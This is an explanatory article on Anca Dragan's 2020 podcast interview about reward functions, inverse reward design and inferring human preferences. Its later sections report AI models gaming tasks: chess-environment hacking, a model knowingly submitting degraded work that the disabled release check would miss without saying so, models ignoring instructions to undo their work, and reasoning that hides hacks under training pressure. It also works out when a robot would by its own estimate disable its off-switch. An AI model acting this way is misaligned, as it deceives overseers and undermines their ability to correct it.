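# Anca Dragan on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2020): reward engineering and human-robot interaction

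## The episode and the problem Dragan sets out

*Anca Dragan: Human-Robot Interaction and Reward Engineering*, episode 81 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, came out in March 2020 and runs for 98 minutes. In it, the AI researcher Lex Fridman interviews Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. She spends much of the episode on robots that work near people or for them, and on what such robots should try to achieve. Engineers express that aim as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or course of action. The robot tries to make this number as large as possible. Dragan makes her central claim a little over an hour in, when she answers "we don't" to Fridman's question about how we come up with good reward functions.

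She means this fairly literally. An engineer can think up some typical situations and adjust the rule until the robot behaves well in them, but nobody knows how to make sure that the same rule will produce good behavior in every situation the robot later encounters. Dragan adds that she used to think the difficulty came from users having their own wishes, and only later realized that rewards are hard to write even when there is no user. The first hour of the conversation is mostly about users and the other people a robot meets.

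At the time, Dragan ran Berkeley's InterACT Lab, which works on algorithms for robots that have to coordinate with people, and was a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to a speaker biography for the L4DC conference. Fridman introduces her as a consultant to the self-driving car company Waymo who is speaking purely as an academic. An undated biography titled *Anca Dragan*, from her years as an assistant professor, lists her as a staff research scientist at Waymo, advising the team in charge of prediction and planning. She has since taken leave from Berkeley to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, according to her own biography on Underline, a site for conference talks. By July 2025 she was working on the company's Gemini models.

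### What changes when people are around

Researchers in human-robot interaction study, among other things, how a robot should hold a conversation and what it should look like. Dragan mentions, for example, that people behave differently toward a taller robot than a shorter one. She sets these questions aside and starts from a task that a robot can already do in isolation. She then asks how the problem changes when the robot has to do the task for its real purpose, which is to help a person.

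A household robot that carries coffee from the kitchen to a desk can illustrate the vocabulary. The state is the situation at one moment, including where the robot, the cup and the people in the room are. An action is the robot's next small movement. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from kitchen to desk, and a policy is a rule for what the robot does in each situation, including those that don't come up on this trip. The reward function scores the robot's behavior. It might take off points for every second the trip lasts and more points for every moment the robot spends close to a person. Dragan's own example, for a robot arm, also combines how much it matters to keep away from people with how much it matters to be efficient.

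When a robot works in an empty room, the engineer only has to write the reward function, and the robot only has to search for the trajectory with the highest score. Adding people changes this problem in two ways.

One problem is that the robot no longer acts alone. If Dragan sends a robot to the cafeteria for a coffee, other people will be reaching for things in the same space and making their own decisions. Even if its task is specified exactly, the robot still has to fit its movements in with theirs. This problem is especially acute for self-driving cars.

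The other change concerns whose objective the robot should serve. A programmer can specify a task and have the robot do it. But once the robot is in somebody's home, that person has preferences about how the house should be cleaned and how close the robot should come. Dragan thinks the robot should optimize for those preferences rather than the programmer's.

A robot can face one of these problems without the other. A robot vacuum that runs while everyone is at work has nobody to coordinate with, but it can still clean in a way its owner dislikes. Dragan wants answers that work on any hardware, and says the same principles should apply to cars and quadrotors, with some extra work to adapt them to each. The biography from her years as an assistant professor lists the same two aims, coordinating with people in shared spaces and learning what they want, so the definition she gives Fridman describes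 her standing research program.

### Predicting people and knowing what they want

To coordinate with people, a robot needs to predict what they will do, and to serve them it needs to infer what they want. Dragan regards these as almost the same task, though she says not everyone agrees.

Her reason is that people act to achieve something, so a robot that can work out someone's aim from their behavior has most of what it needs to anticipate their next move. Later in the conversation she gives a second reason, which I think is stronger.

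Assuming that people have intentions narrows the range of policies a robot could fit to recorded human behavior. Without that assumption, too many different policies fit any set of recordings, and they predict different behavior in situations unlike the recorded ones.

Dragan does not say who disagrees or why, but the case against her is easy to construct. Suppose someone walks the long way round the living room every morning because a chair blocks the short way. A robot can predict tomorrow's route perfectly from the last thirty mornings without having learned whether this person likes to keep a distance from others. Good prediction in familiar conditions is weak evidence that the robot understands the person. The difference shows only when conditions change, such as when somebody moves the chair, and Dragan is worried about such changes.

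### From behavior back to reward

Dragan relies on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent has a reward function and learns by trial and error which behavior scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent starts from observed behavior and infers the reward function behind it. For example, a robot can work out a person's driving style after watching them drive for a while, or infer the tradeoffs a person is making when they show it how they want the house cleaned.

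The simplest version assumes that people act optimally to get what they want. The robot works out the best trajectory under each candidate reward function and keeps those whose best trajectory matches what the person did. Dragan calls this model of people remarkably simple and says robotics has had some success with it.

It has two relevant weaknesses. A reward function that gives every trajectory the same number makes all behavior optimal, so no demonstration can rule it out. A single slip also has too large an effect. If a person who cares about distance once cuts through the crowd in a hurry, the robot must permanently rule out that they care about distance.

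Dragan traces the model of optimal choice to economics. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern described people as maximizing utility, a number that stands for how much they value an outcome. In the late 1950s the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard added noise to account for the fact that people tend to choose the better option but do not always do so. Roboticists call their version of this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose formula for the states of a physical system has the same form.

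### The formula, worked through once

On the podcast Dragan describes the probability of a choice as proportional to its utility. That is shorthand, since on a literal reading nobody would ever choose an option worth zero. The usual formula puts the reward in an exponent:

P(option) is proportional to exp(β × reward of the option)

To get probabilities, the robot divides each option's exponential by the sum over all the options. The number β (beta) represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option, as in the simple version of inverse reinforcement learning. Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten points to every option doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is meaningful only once the scale of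 the rewards is fixed.

Suppose a person shows the coffee robot how to cross the room. One route goes wide around the people, and a shorter one goes between them. The robot considers two hypotheses about what the person values. If the person values distance from people, the wide route is worth 2 and the short one 0. If the person values speed, the wide route is worth 0 and the short one 1. The robot initially treats the hypotheses as equally likely, and the person takes the wide route.

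With β = 1, someone who values distance takes the wide route with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or about 88%. Someone who values speed takes it with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)), or about 27%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the robot's belief that the person values distance is then 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β, and its last column shows the robot's belief if the person takes the short route instead.

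| β | Takes wide route if they value distance | Takes wide route if they value speed | Belief in "values distance" after a wide route | Belief in "values distance" after a short route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 77% | 14% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 5% | 95% | 0.3% |

The person behaves the same way in every row of the wide-route column. The robot's belief moves from even odds to near certainty only because its assumption about how careful people are changes.

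Suppose people behave as β = 1 describes but the robot assumes β = 3. On any given trip, more than a quarter of those who value speed will take the wide route by chance, and after one such trip the robot will be 95% sure that they value distance. Setting β too low is also bad, because the robot learns slowly and stays uncertain about what people value even when their choices have been quite clear. A robot that assumes β = 1 needs to see three wide routes in a row to be as confident as the β = 3 robot is after one.

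The noise fixes some of the problems with the simple version. A single short route no longer rules out "values distance", although at β = 3 it nearly does. A wide route now also counts as evidence against the reward function that scores everything equally, because it had only a 50% chance under that function, compared with 88% for someone who values distance.

The same numbers show why Dragan puts prediction and inference together. Before the demonstration, a robot that assumes β = 1 puts the probability that the person will take the wide route at 57%. Afterwards it puts the probability of a wide route next time at 74%, only because it has updated its belief about what the person wants. It could use that belief to make predictions in a different room, where it has never seen this person walk.

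Real problems have far more than two routes, so the sum in the formula has to cover every trajectory the person might have taken, which is usually impossible to compute exactly. Dragan also acknowledges that in some tasks people's choices do not fit the formula at any sensible β.

### The link to value alignment

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. The second of Dragan's two changes, serving the user's objective instead of the programmer's, is that problem in a domestic setting, though the phrase never comes up in the conversation. According to her Underline biography, alignment is one of the core problems her lab has worked on since it began. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes the lab's work in the same terms, covering robots, cars, large language models and recommendation systems. In the abstract of *What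 to optimize for*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, Dragan writes that she had suspected since graduate school that what to optimize, rather than how, was "the deeper and harder question."

Dragan's "we don't" applies to expert programmers as much as to users. Because programmers don't write down even their own wishes correctly, alignment takes more than asking users what they want and passing the answers on. Her group's response was inverse reward design, which treats the reward function an engineer writes as evidence about what the engineer wants.

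## Why a written reward should not be taken literally

Dragan argues that a reward function has to produce the right behavior in every situation the robot meets, but engineers can tune it only on the situations they think of. She expects it to produce the wrong behavior in some of the situations they miss.

This last step generalizes from experience and does not follow strictly from the others. A function tuned on ten rooms may well work in an eleventh, but it fails if the eleventh contains something that matters to people and that was absent from the first ten or never varied across them. Dragan expects this to happen because so many things matter. She talks of engineers forgetting "50 bazillion" of them, and each one also needs the right weight against the others. She had been tuning such functions for ten years, and admits that she ignored the problem for a while.

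Engineers no longer write rules for behavior, because the robot works out what to do in each situation from the reward. Dragan thinks much of the tuning that AI was supposed to spare them has moved from the behavior to the reward, though she concedes that there is far less of it than before. Still, a mistake in the reward function can affect behavior anywhere, not just in the cases that a single rule would cover.

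Fridman suggests that Dragan means suboptimal behavior out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those the engineer designed for. She replies that the behavior is optimal for what the engineer specified but isn't what the engineer wants. A better planner helps when a robot searches badly for a good trajectory, but when the reward is misspecified, it finds the unwanted behavior more reliably.

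Fridman then says that this sounds more like a human problem than a robotics problem. Dragan agrees and brings up Goodhart's law, the principle that a metric stops being a good metric once an organization turns it into a target. For example, if a call center pays its staff for short calls, some of them will hang up on customers.

She has a similar worry about the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which tell robots not to harm humans, to obey orders and to protect themselves. She has to turn words into mathematics, so somebody would have to define "harm" as a function of states and actions, and that function would be another proxy reward. People also don't always manage to say what they want, so she would like robots to interpret orders in context. Hard constraints on a robot's behavior have the same problem. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated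 Proxies* that constraints replace the difficulty of designing a reward with the difficulty of specifying the constraints.

### Inverse reward design

Dragan tells Fridman that robots put too much weight on the reward function their designers write. She says it is good evidence about what the designer wants, not "gospel", and the robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Dragan co-wrote, turned this idea into a procedure.

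They compare the procedure to how people understand a sentence such as "some of the apples are red". Listeners conclude that not all the apples are red, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. A robot can reason the same way about why its designer wrote one reward function and not another.

In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass and dirt, so she writes a proxy reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests the proxy in a training environment with only grass and dirt, and doesn't consider that the robot might later encounter lava.

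The robot needs an assumption that links Alice's proxy to her intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behavior in the training environment:

P(proxy, given the intended reward) is proportional to exp(β × value of the proxy's behavior in training)

The value here is the intended reward the robot would collect on average if it followed the proxy in training. This is the noisy-rationality formula again, except that Alice chooses a reward function instead of a route, and β stands for how good she is at designing rewards.

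The robot then applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior, its updated belief about which reward Alice intended. Suppose she could have written a proxy that penalizes grass or one that ignores it. The penalty improves the training behavior if she dislikes grass, but causes pointless detours if she doesn't mind it. Her choice to include the penalty is therefore evidence that she dislikes grass, just as the wide route was evidence that the person with the coffee robot valued distance.

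Alice's proxy, however, is no evidence about whether lava is dangerous, because the training environment has no lava. Each proxy she could have written leads to training behavior of the same value whether she thinks that lava is harmless or that it carries a 10-point penalty. Both hypotheses therefore explain her choice equally well, and they keep their prior odds, say 95 to 5.

Now the robot meets lava. By the proxy, a route through the lava scores 5 and a detour scores 4.

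| | Through the lava | Detour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score if lava is harmless (95%) | 5 | 4 |
| Score if lava costs 10 (5%) | −5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4 |
| Worst case | −5 | 4 |

A robot that plans for the average of the plausible rewards drives into the lava unless it estimates the chance of harm at more than 10%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, by choosing the trajectory whose lowest score under any plausible reward is as high as possible. That robot takes the detour. Caution alone would be useless, because a robot that was uncertain about everything would also be uncertain about the grass penalty that Alice had tested. The posterior limits the robot's uncertainty to matters on which training provided no evidence.

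In practice the robot cannot consider every possible reward function, so it samples some from the posterior and guards against the worst of them. With the odds above, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no reward function that penalizes lava, and a sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance. The researchers got more robust results when the robot took the worst case separately at each time step. Then a sampled reward function only has to be right about one kind of terrain, not all of them.

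Computing the posterior also takes a lot of computation. For each reward that Alice might have intended, the robot has to compare her proxy with all the others she could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. One shortcut is to sample some of those alternatives. The other is for the robot to work out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treat this behavior as expert demonstrations, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The better Alice is assumed to be at designing rewards, the more demonstrations the robot includes.

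### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps they called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They compared the share of runs in which their robot touched lava with the share for a robot that took the proxy literally.

In two of the four versions, the robot had sensors that identified the terrain type. One version tested for side effects. The robot could recognize lava, but the proxy's weight on lava had made no difference in training. The other version tested for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. The robot had two sensors whose readings always matched in training, but on the test map, one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. In both versions, the robot using inverse reward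 design touched lava less often than the one that took the proxy literally. In the second, it also tended to head for a target that both sensors recognized.

The other two versions had no label for lava. The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The proxy reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted this reward to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrain, the robot still avoided lava, much as it had with labels.

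Both the literal robot and the cautious one did worse when the researchers trained a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target, and attached the rewards to its output. The classifier had to put lava into one of those three categories, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as a target. The cautious robot's inference problem also became harder. This setup is probably the closest to a real robot's, which usually has a trained perception system between the sensors and the reward.

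Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids unexpected good things, such as a giant pot of gold in their example, as well as bad ones. If an unfamiliar patch has a 95% chance of adding 10 points and a 5% chance of subtracting 10, the route across it averages 14 points, but the robot still takes the detour worth 4.

The method also considers only linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features of the situation. If no such sum comes close to what the designer wants, the robot can't infer it. The repeated planning would be slow in a complex environment. The model of the designer treats mistakes as random and independent, but real designers may repeat the same mistake. No human designers took part in the experiment, so it doesn't show how well the model fits them.

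The authors expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) followed up on this with a robot that asks the designer to compare candidate reward functions. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), which Dragan co-authored, the designer writes a separate proxy reward for each training environment and the robot combines them.

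### Staying close to familiar behavior

Laidlaw and colleagues instead let the robot keep the proxy but limit how far it may stray from behavior for which the proxy is known to work. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. They call a reward function a proxy if it correlates with the intended reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define reward hacking as optimizing a policy for the proxy and getting less of the intended reward than the base policy earns. The first condition excludes reward functions unrelated to the goal, and the second distinguishes hacking from merely mediocre results.

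One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and uses average speed as a proxy. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the researchers optimized for average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moved freely, which raised the average, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

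Alice's robot encountered lava because there was lava in its environment. In the traffic example, the optimization itself produced the strange situation, since human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good. More testing of the proxy in ordinary traffic would not have revealed the problem. I think this effect of optimization is the stronger reason to distrust a written reward, because it applies even when the environment stays the same.

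The remedy is a penalty for departing from the base policy:

maximize: proxy reward − λ × √χ², with λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. It grows very quickly when the new policy often leads to situations that were rare under the base policy. The symbol σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the intended reward. The square root in λ rises from 0.44 at r = 0.9 to 0.8 at r = 0.6, so a worse proxy needs a larger penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in proxy reward is larger than the penalty, the intended reward has also risen.

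They tried this in several simulated settings. Besides the traffic policy, one policy set lockdown levels in a pandemic, with a proxy that left out political downsides, and another gave insulin to diabetes patients, with a proxy that put the cost of insulin first. They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward function learned from people's preferences. A small learned reward function served as the proxy, and a larger one stood in for the intended reward. The table shows the intended reward each policy earned, and higher is better.

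| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on intended reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |

In every case, optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and adding the penalty reversed this. The penalty recovered most of the possible gain in traffic and insulin but little in the pandemic, presumably because a good policy there looks quite different from the base policy, as in the pot of gold problem. These figures use the best penalty strength for each setting. A designer who can't measure the intended reward would have to guess that strength, although the χ² penalty worked reasonably well over a range of strengths.

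### Reward hacking in language models

Dragan was talking about robots, but much of the recent evidence comes from language models. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The models pursued the stated goal by means the game's rules exclude. Because they had no realistic chance of winning fairly, these percentages don't measure how often models cheat at ordinary work.

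*why do models task game*, a 2026 study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, gives a more realistic case. The researchers asked the model to get a chart's drawing time below 150 milliseconds, then mark the work as ready if it succeeded or undo its changes if it failed. A local script checked that the chart still looked the same, but the automatic check before release was switched off. In one run the model reached 143 milliseconds with a chart that was only a 7.7% match to the original. It noted in its reasoning that the release check would not catch this, and submitted the work without mentioning the change. This happened in 2 of 77 runs. The study found that the model's beliefs about oversight influenced whether it cheated.

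The same study found that several models would override explicit instructions to undo their work. This doesn't fit Dragan's account very well, because the instructions covered the case and the models did not follow them. A robot planner uses its reward function to choose actions, whereas a language model's rewards shape it during training. What the model learns can differ from both the reward and the instructions it later receives, so a more careful reading of the written objective would not fix the problem.

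Google, where Dragan now works, has since published a clear example of Goodhart's law. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google estimated the effect in a small training run that did not feed into any production model. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

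Talk of hacking had been a useful sign that the model was doing it, until the training pressure turned that talk into a target.

There is also evidence of improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Developers can evidently reduce cheating once they know to look for it. Dragan's claim is about situations they haven't thought of, so lower cheating rates on known tests don't refute it, and no finite set of tests could.

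It is unclear whether anyone uses inverse reward design at scale. Laidlaw and colleagues mention it only as an earlier proposal, even though Dragan worked on both papers. By their account, the usual safeguard in RLHF is a penalty on departures from the model's earlier behavior, measured by KL divergence, which penalizes unusual outputs less than χ² divergence does. Like inverse reward design, this penalty is based on the idea that a proxy is reliable only near the behavior it was made for, but it takes much less work because nobody has to infer what the designer intended.

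## Reading what people want from what they do

Engineers write reward functions to try to tell a robot what they want. People also reveal what they want unintentionally, which Dragan calls leaked information.

Dragan's examples involve a home robot with an arm. In one, someone pushes the arm away when it comes too close. In another, someone panics and hits the emergency stop. In a third, the robot enters a home and finds shoes lined up on the floor. It never saw anyone arrange them, but somebody must have thought it was worth the effort.

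Engineers could already make a robot resist a push as a disturbance, or let its arm go slack so that the person could move it easily. Either way, the robot will come just as close next time. Dragan argues that if a person intervenes while the robot is doing the best thing by its reward function, the reward function is probably wrong, so the robot should change its objective as well as its arm's position.

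### One formula for several kinds of behavior

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the noisy-rationality formula to all three examples. It treats each act as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as one. The robot also needs a mapping from each option to a trajectory, because a reward function scores trajectories and can't score a push directly.

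| What the robot observes | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A push on the arm | Every push they could have given at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the point the push leads to |
| The stop button | Press it or do nothing | Pressing: the trajectory so far, then standing still. Doing nothing: the trajectory as planned |
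| Shoes in a line | Every state the room could have been in | Anything the person could have done that ends in that state |

Suppose a robot with a stop button is about to cross a room with a vase in its way. Stopping is worth 0 to the person watching. Carrying on is worth −4 if they care about the vase and +1 if they don't. With β = 1, someone who cares about the vase presses the button with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−4)), or 98.2%. Someone who doesn't care still presses it with probability exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)), or 26.9%. If the robot starts out considering both cases equally likely, a press raises its belief that the person cares about the vase from 50% to 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.269), or about 79%.

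If nobody presses, the belief falls to about 2%, so doing nothing is much stronger evidence than pressing, provided the person was watching and could reach the button. If they were in the kitchen, they made no choice, and the robot has no good reason to be almost certain that the vase is worthless. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk. When the set of options is implicit, the robot never sees it, so it may assume the wrong set and infer a worse reward.

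Fridman points out that a safety driver might take over from a self-driving car for a million reasons. Dragan agrees that many things can explain a single push, and says the robot may need much more data. The formula multiplies the evidence from separate acts, so a second press would raise the robot's confidence from 79% to 93%. This assumes that the acts are independent once the reward is fixed. If the person pressed both times because the motor was too loud, the robot becomes more confident about the vase for the wrong reason.

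How a person chooses to intervene is also evidence of what they want. If someone hits the stop button when they could have nudged the robot's arm, they presumably thought a nudge wouldn't be enough.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and their co-authors argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that a robot has a reason to let people press the button if it is unsure of its objective. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the vase matters. Carrying on regardless is worth 0.5 on average, while leaving the decision to someone who presses only when the vase matters is worth 0.9. The main objection is that this reason disappears once the robot is confident, even if it is wrong. The reason also weakens if people press by mistake. With a 1% chance that the vase matters and a person as noisy as the one above, the robot would do better, by its own estimate, to disable the button, because carrying on regardless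 is worth 0.95 and leaving the button working is worth 0.72.

### What a room shows about the people in it

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, including Dragan, tested the idea behind the shoes example in small simulated grids in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In the basic test, Alice has been moving around a room for a while and then sends a robot to a purple door. She rewards it for reaching the door but forgets to mention the vase on the way.

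The vase is still intact when the robot arrives. For each reward function Alice might have, the robot calculates how likely her actions would have been to leave the room as it is now. If she didn't care about the vase, she would have been more likely to take a route that broke it, so the intact vase is evidence that she does care. The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one she wrote.

The researchers compared this with three simpler robots. One followed the written reward literally, one was also penalized for any change to the room, and one was penalized for actions that made some situations unreachable, such as breaking a vase. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted.

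| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for unreachable situations | Inference from the room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase in the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick, with no written reward | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train that needs a battery the reward doesn't mention | No | No | No | Yes |
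| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that was penalized for any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the last test, Alice had no occasion to break the vase, so finding it intact told the robot inferring her preferences nothing about whether she cared about it, and the robot went through it. When the researchers didn't tell that robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because she might have come past and left it intact on purpose.

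Dragan tells Fridman that her messy house doesn't mean she likes mess, because she can't do everything and put her effort into something else. The apple test has the same problem, since the robot's conclusion depends on how long it assumes Alice has been working. Two apples in her basket after a few steps suggest that she wants apples, but if the robot assumes she had 100 steps, it concludes that she hardly cares, because she could have picked many more.

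The method also misses preferences that nobody had to act on. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there. The method requires exact knowledge of how the grid works and a list of relevant features written by hand.

In *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced the list with learned features and moved to simulated bodies with joints. Their program starts from a snapshot of the body and runs a learned model backward in time to reconstruct how it got there. For tasks with a known reward, such as running, they trained policies on that reward, took the snapshots from those policies, and hid the reward from the program.

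The results were mixed. Given ten snapshots of a simulated cheetah running forward, the program learned to run and scored 6,917, compared with 13,236 for the policy trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, which rewarded the cheetah for resembling the average snapshot, scored 6,245. For running backward, the simpler method scored 12,829 and the program 7,917. The snapshots include the speed of each joint, so a snapshot of a running cheetah nearly reveals the task. Reconstructing the past did help when the cheetah was balancing on its front leg. A separate algorithm had discovered this skill, and there was no true reward to score it by. Judging by the videos, the program learned it fairly well from one snapshot, though the cheetah sometimes fell over, and the simpler method produced nothing similar.

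Both studies used only simulated behavior. Working out what people want is harder in real homes, partly because several people usually live in them and the state of a room is a compromise among them.

### When people look random

All of this assumes that people's choices at least tend toward what they want. In the Atari game Lunar Lander, where the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags, most people crash. The noisy-rationality formula fits such play only with a β close to 0, and a robot that assumes β = 0 learns nothing about where the player is trying to go.

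Dragan says that some days she wants to switch jobs because human behavior is so hard to make sense of. But she has some hope that people are fairly rational given what they believe about the world. For example, a player who crashes may be steering quite well for the simpler physics they think the craft follows.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, tested this with 12 people. Each played 45 rounds with help from a program and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first. The game assigned one of nine landing sites, so the researchers knew each player's goal and could hold it fixed while searching for the physics under which the players' actions made the most sense. The best fit was a slower game with weaker forces, and players acted as if they underestimated gravity.

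The program used this result to help players without needing to know the landing site. Whenever a player fired a thruster, the program worked out where the craft would have gone under the slower physics, then chose the action that would take the real craft there.

Players landed significantly more often with help and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "I didn't crash" rose only from 1.17 to 3.00, so players still crashed often. They also switched between thrusters faster, at 84 actions per minute instead of 18.

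The help slowed the craft by 30% on average, and the study compared it only with no help, so a program that just slowed everything down might have helped somewhat too. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the real one takes too much thought. The study is good evidence that players' mistakes follow a pattern a program can correct, but weaker evidence that the pattern comes from false beliefs. Dragan calls the result "not conclusive in any way".

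People may also be unsure what they like. Dragan gives the example of someone choosing from the Netflix menu while still discovering their own taste. A system that treats the choice as a settled preference will learn something false, even though the viewer chose sensibly given what they knew.

### Telling goals from beliefs

Once a robot can explain behavior by false beliefs, it has too many possible explanations. A person who takes the wide route around a group may value distance from people, may value speed and wrongly believe that the short route is blocked, or may enjoy being close to people but choose routes badly.

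The noisy-rationality formula can't rule out the last explanation, absurd as it sounds. The probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the reward, so flipping the sign of both changes nothing. Someone who likes distance and usually chooses well and someone who dislikes distance and usually chooses badly behave identically in every room and on every trip, so more data doesn't help. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because the two differ only by a pair of minus signs.

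In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made the general argument that to infer people's goals from their behavior, a robot needs assumptions about how people choose, and it can't get those assumptions from the behavior itself.

Reddy and colleagues found that the problem arose in practice in a simulated grid where the user was mistaken about what the controls did. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards. An algorithm that estimated the rewards and the user's beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals.

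In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) describes noisy rationality as useful but "completely wrong". She reports a theoretical result that even a tiny error in the model of people can have a catastrophic effect on the learned reward if it falls in the wrong place. She also reports that a better model of people guarantees a better reward if human behavior is log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means that plotting the logarithm of the probability of what the person did against the possible rewards gives a single hill. If there are two hills of similar height, a small error can change which is higher, and the robot's best guess jumps to a very different reward. Dragan thinks human behavior probably fails this condition, but not by much.

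The Lunar Lander study avoided the impossibility argument by getting people's goals from a source other than their behavior. A home robot could do the same if its owner were willing to perform a few assigned tasks first, and if the owner's beliefs didn't change afterward.

Another option is to assume a rule for how people form beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses such a rule in a formula for inferring someone's goal and beliefs together from their actions. In its worked version, the rule is that the person knows the state of the world perfectly, which excludes the difficult case where their beliefs are mistaken or incomplete.

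Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, deal with false beliefs more directly. In their setting, a person watches two short clips of a robot and picks the better one. Suppose the robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and the person wrongly believes that leaving by the left edge brings it out on the right, next to the treasure. They will prefer clips in which it heads left. A robot that takes their beliefs to be correct will conclude that they want it at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip as:

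total reward during the clip + V(final state)

V stands for how well the person expects things to go after the clip ends, so the mistaken belief is captured by V and doesn't distort the reward. The robot can separate the two because reward counts at every step and V counts only at the last. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out when they are compared.

They tried this with two simulated people who wanted the robot in the same corner of a five-by-five grid, one of whom believed the robot could take the shortcut through the edge. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer when the clips ended in the same place.

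Marklund and Van Roy also prove that the method finds the right goals if people rank clips by how they imagine the future unfolding. This is compatible with the impossibility argument because they assume that people pick the clip they prefer more often than not, which excludes anyone who usually chooses badly. The method also allows only for mistakes about what happens after the clip, but people can misjudge what happened during it.

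### Learning from human comparisons

Developers now also use the noisy-rationality formula to train language models. In RLHF, people choose between two answers, and developers fit a reward function to those choices. This is the simplest case in Jeon and colleagues' scheme, because the person sees both options and each option is itself the behavior being judged.

Dragan traces the approach to work in 2015 and 2016 with her student Dorsa Sadigh, in which a robot learned a reward function from such comparisons. Jeon and colleagues later found, in small test environments, that demonstrations were the most informative feedback early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

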